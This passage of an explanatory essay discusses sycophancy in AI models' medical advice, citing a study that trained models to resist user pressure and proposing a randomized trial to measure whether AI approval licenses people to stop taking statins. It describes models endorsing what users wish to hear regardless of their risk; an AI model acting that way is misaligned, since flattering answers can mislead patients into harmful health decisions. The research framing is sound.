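| Follows the facts | 40% | 38% | 2% | 2 points | 38 points |

A good model's answers should differ little because of the wish and a lot because of the stent. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between independence from pressure and responsiveness to evidence. They trained five models with separate rewards for qualities such as resisting pressure, staying consistent and getting the facts right. Sycophancy fell on all their measures, and on one outside test it fell by up to 17 points for a kind of pressure the training had not included.

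Even the model in the last row could give someone permission. It endorses stopping in 40 percent of its replies to the man without heart disease, and he can ask again if a reply doesn't endorse it. The test also measures only what models write, so the size of a model's gap might not match its license effect. A gap of 41 points might have no effect if the model's users would have stopped anyway, while a model with no gap might still have a large effect on people who were waiting for any yes.

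### Measuring what people do

Only a study of people's actions can show a license effect. Researchers could recruit statin users who want to stop and whose doctors consider either choice reasonable. Each participant would state how strongly they wanted to stop and estimate their risk with and without the drug. A random third would then read the facts, another third the same facts followed by approval, and the rest nothing. Afterward, everyone would estimate the risks again, and pharmacy records would show who was still collecting their tablets three months later.

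If more people stopped after reading the facts with approval than after reading the facts alone, and the two groups had the same beliefs about the risks, the approval probably worked as permission. The researchers would need to measure those beliefs precisely, since a small change in them could also lead people to stop. A fourth group could read the facts followed by disapproval. If disapproval kept as many people on the drug as approval led to stop, the simpler explanation would be that people deferred to the AI.

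Such a study would have to be fairly large. If 30 percent of people stopped after the facts alone and 40 percent after the facts with approval, the researchers would need about 350 people in each of these two groups for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. For a difference of five percentage points, they would need nearly 1,400 in each. Because they could ethically include only people for whom stopping was a reasonable choice, the results might not apply to someone with a stent or severe epilepsy.
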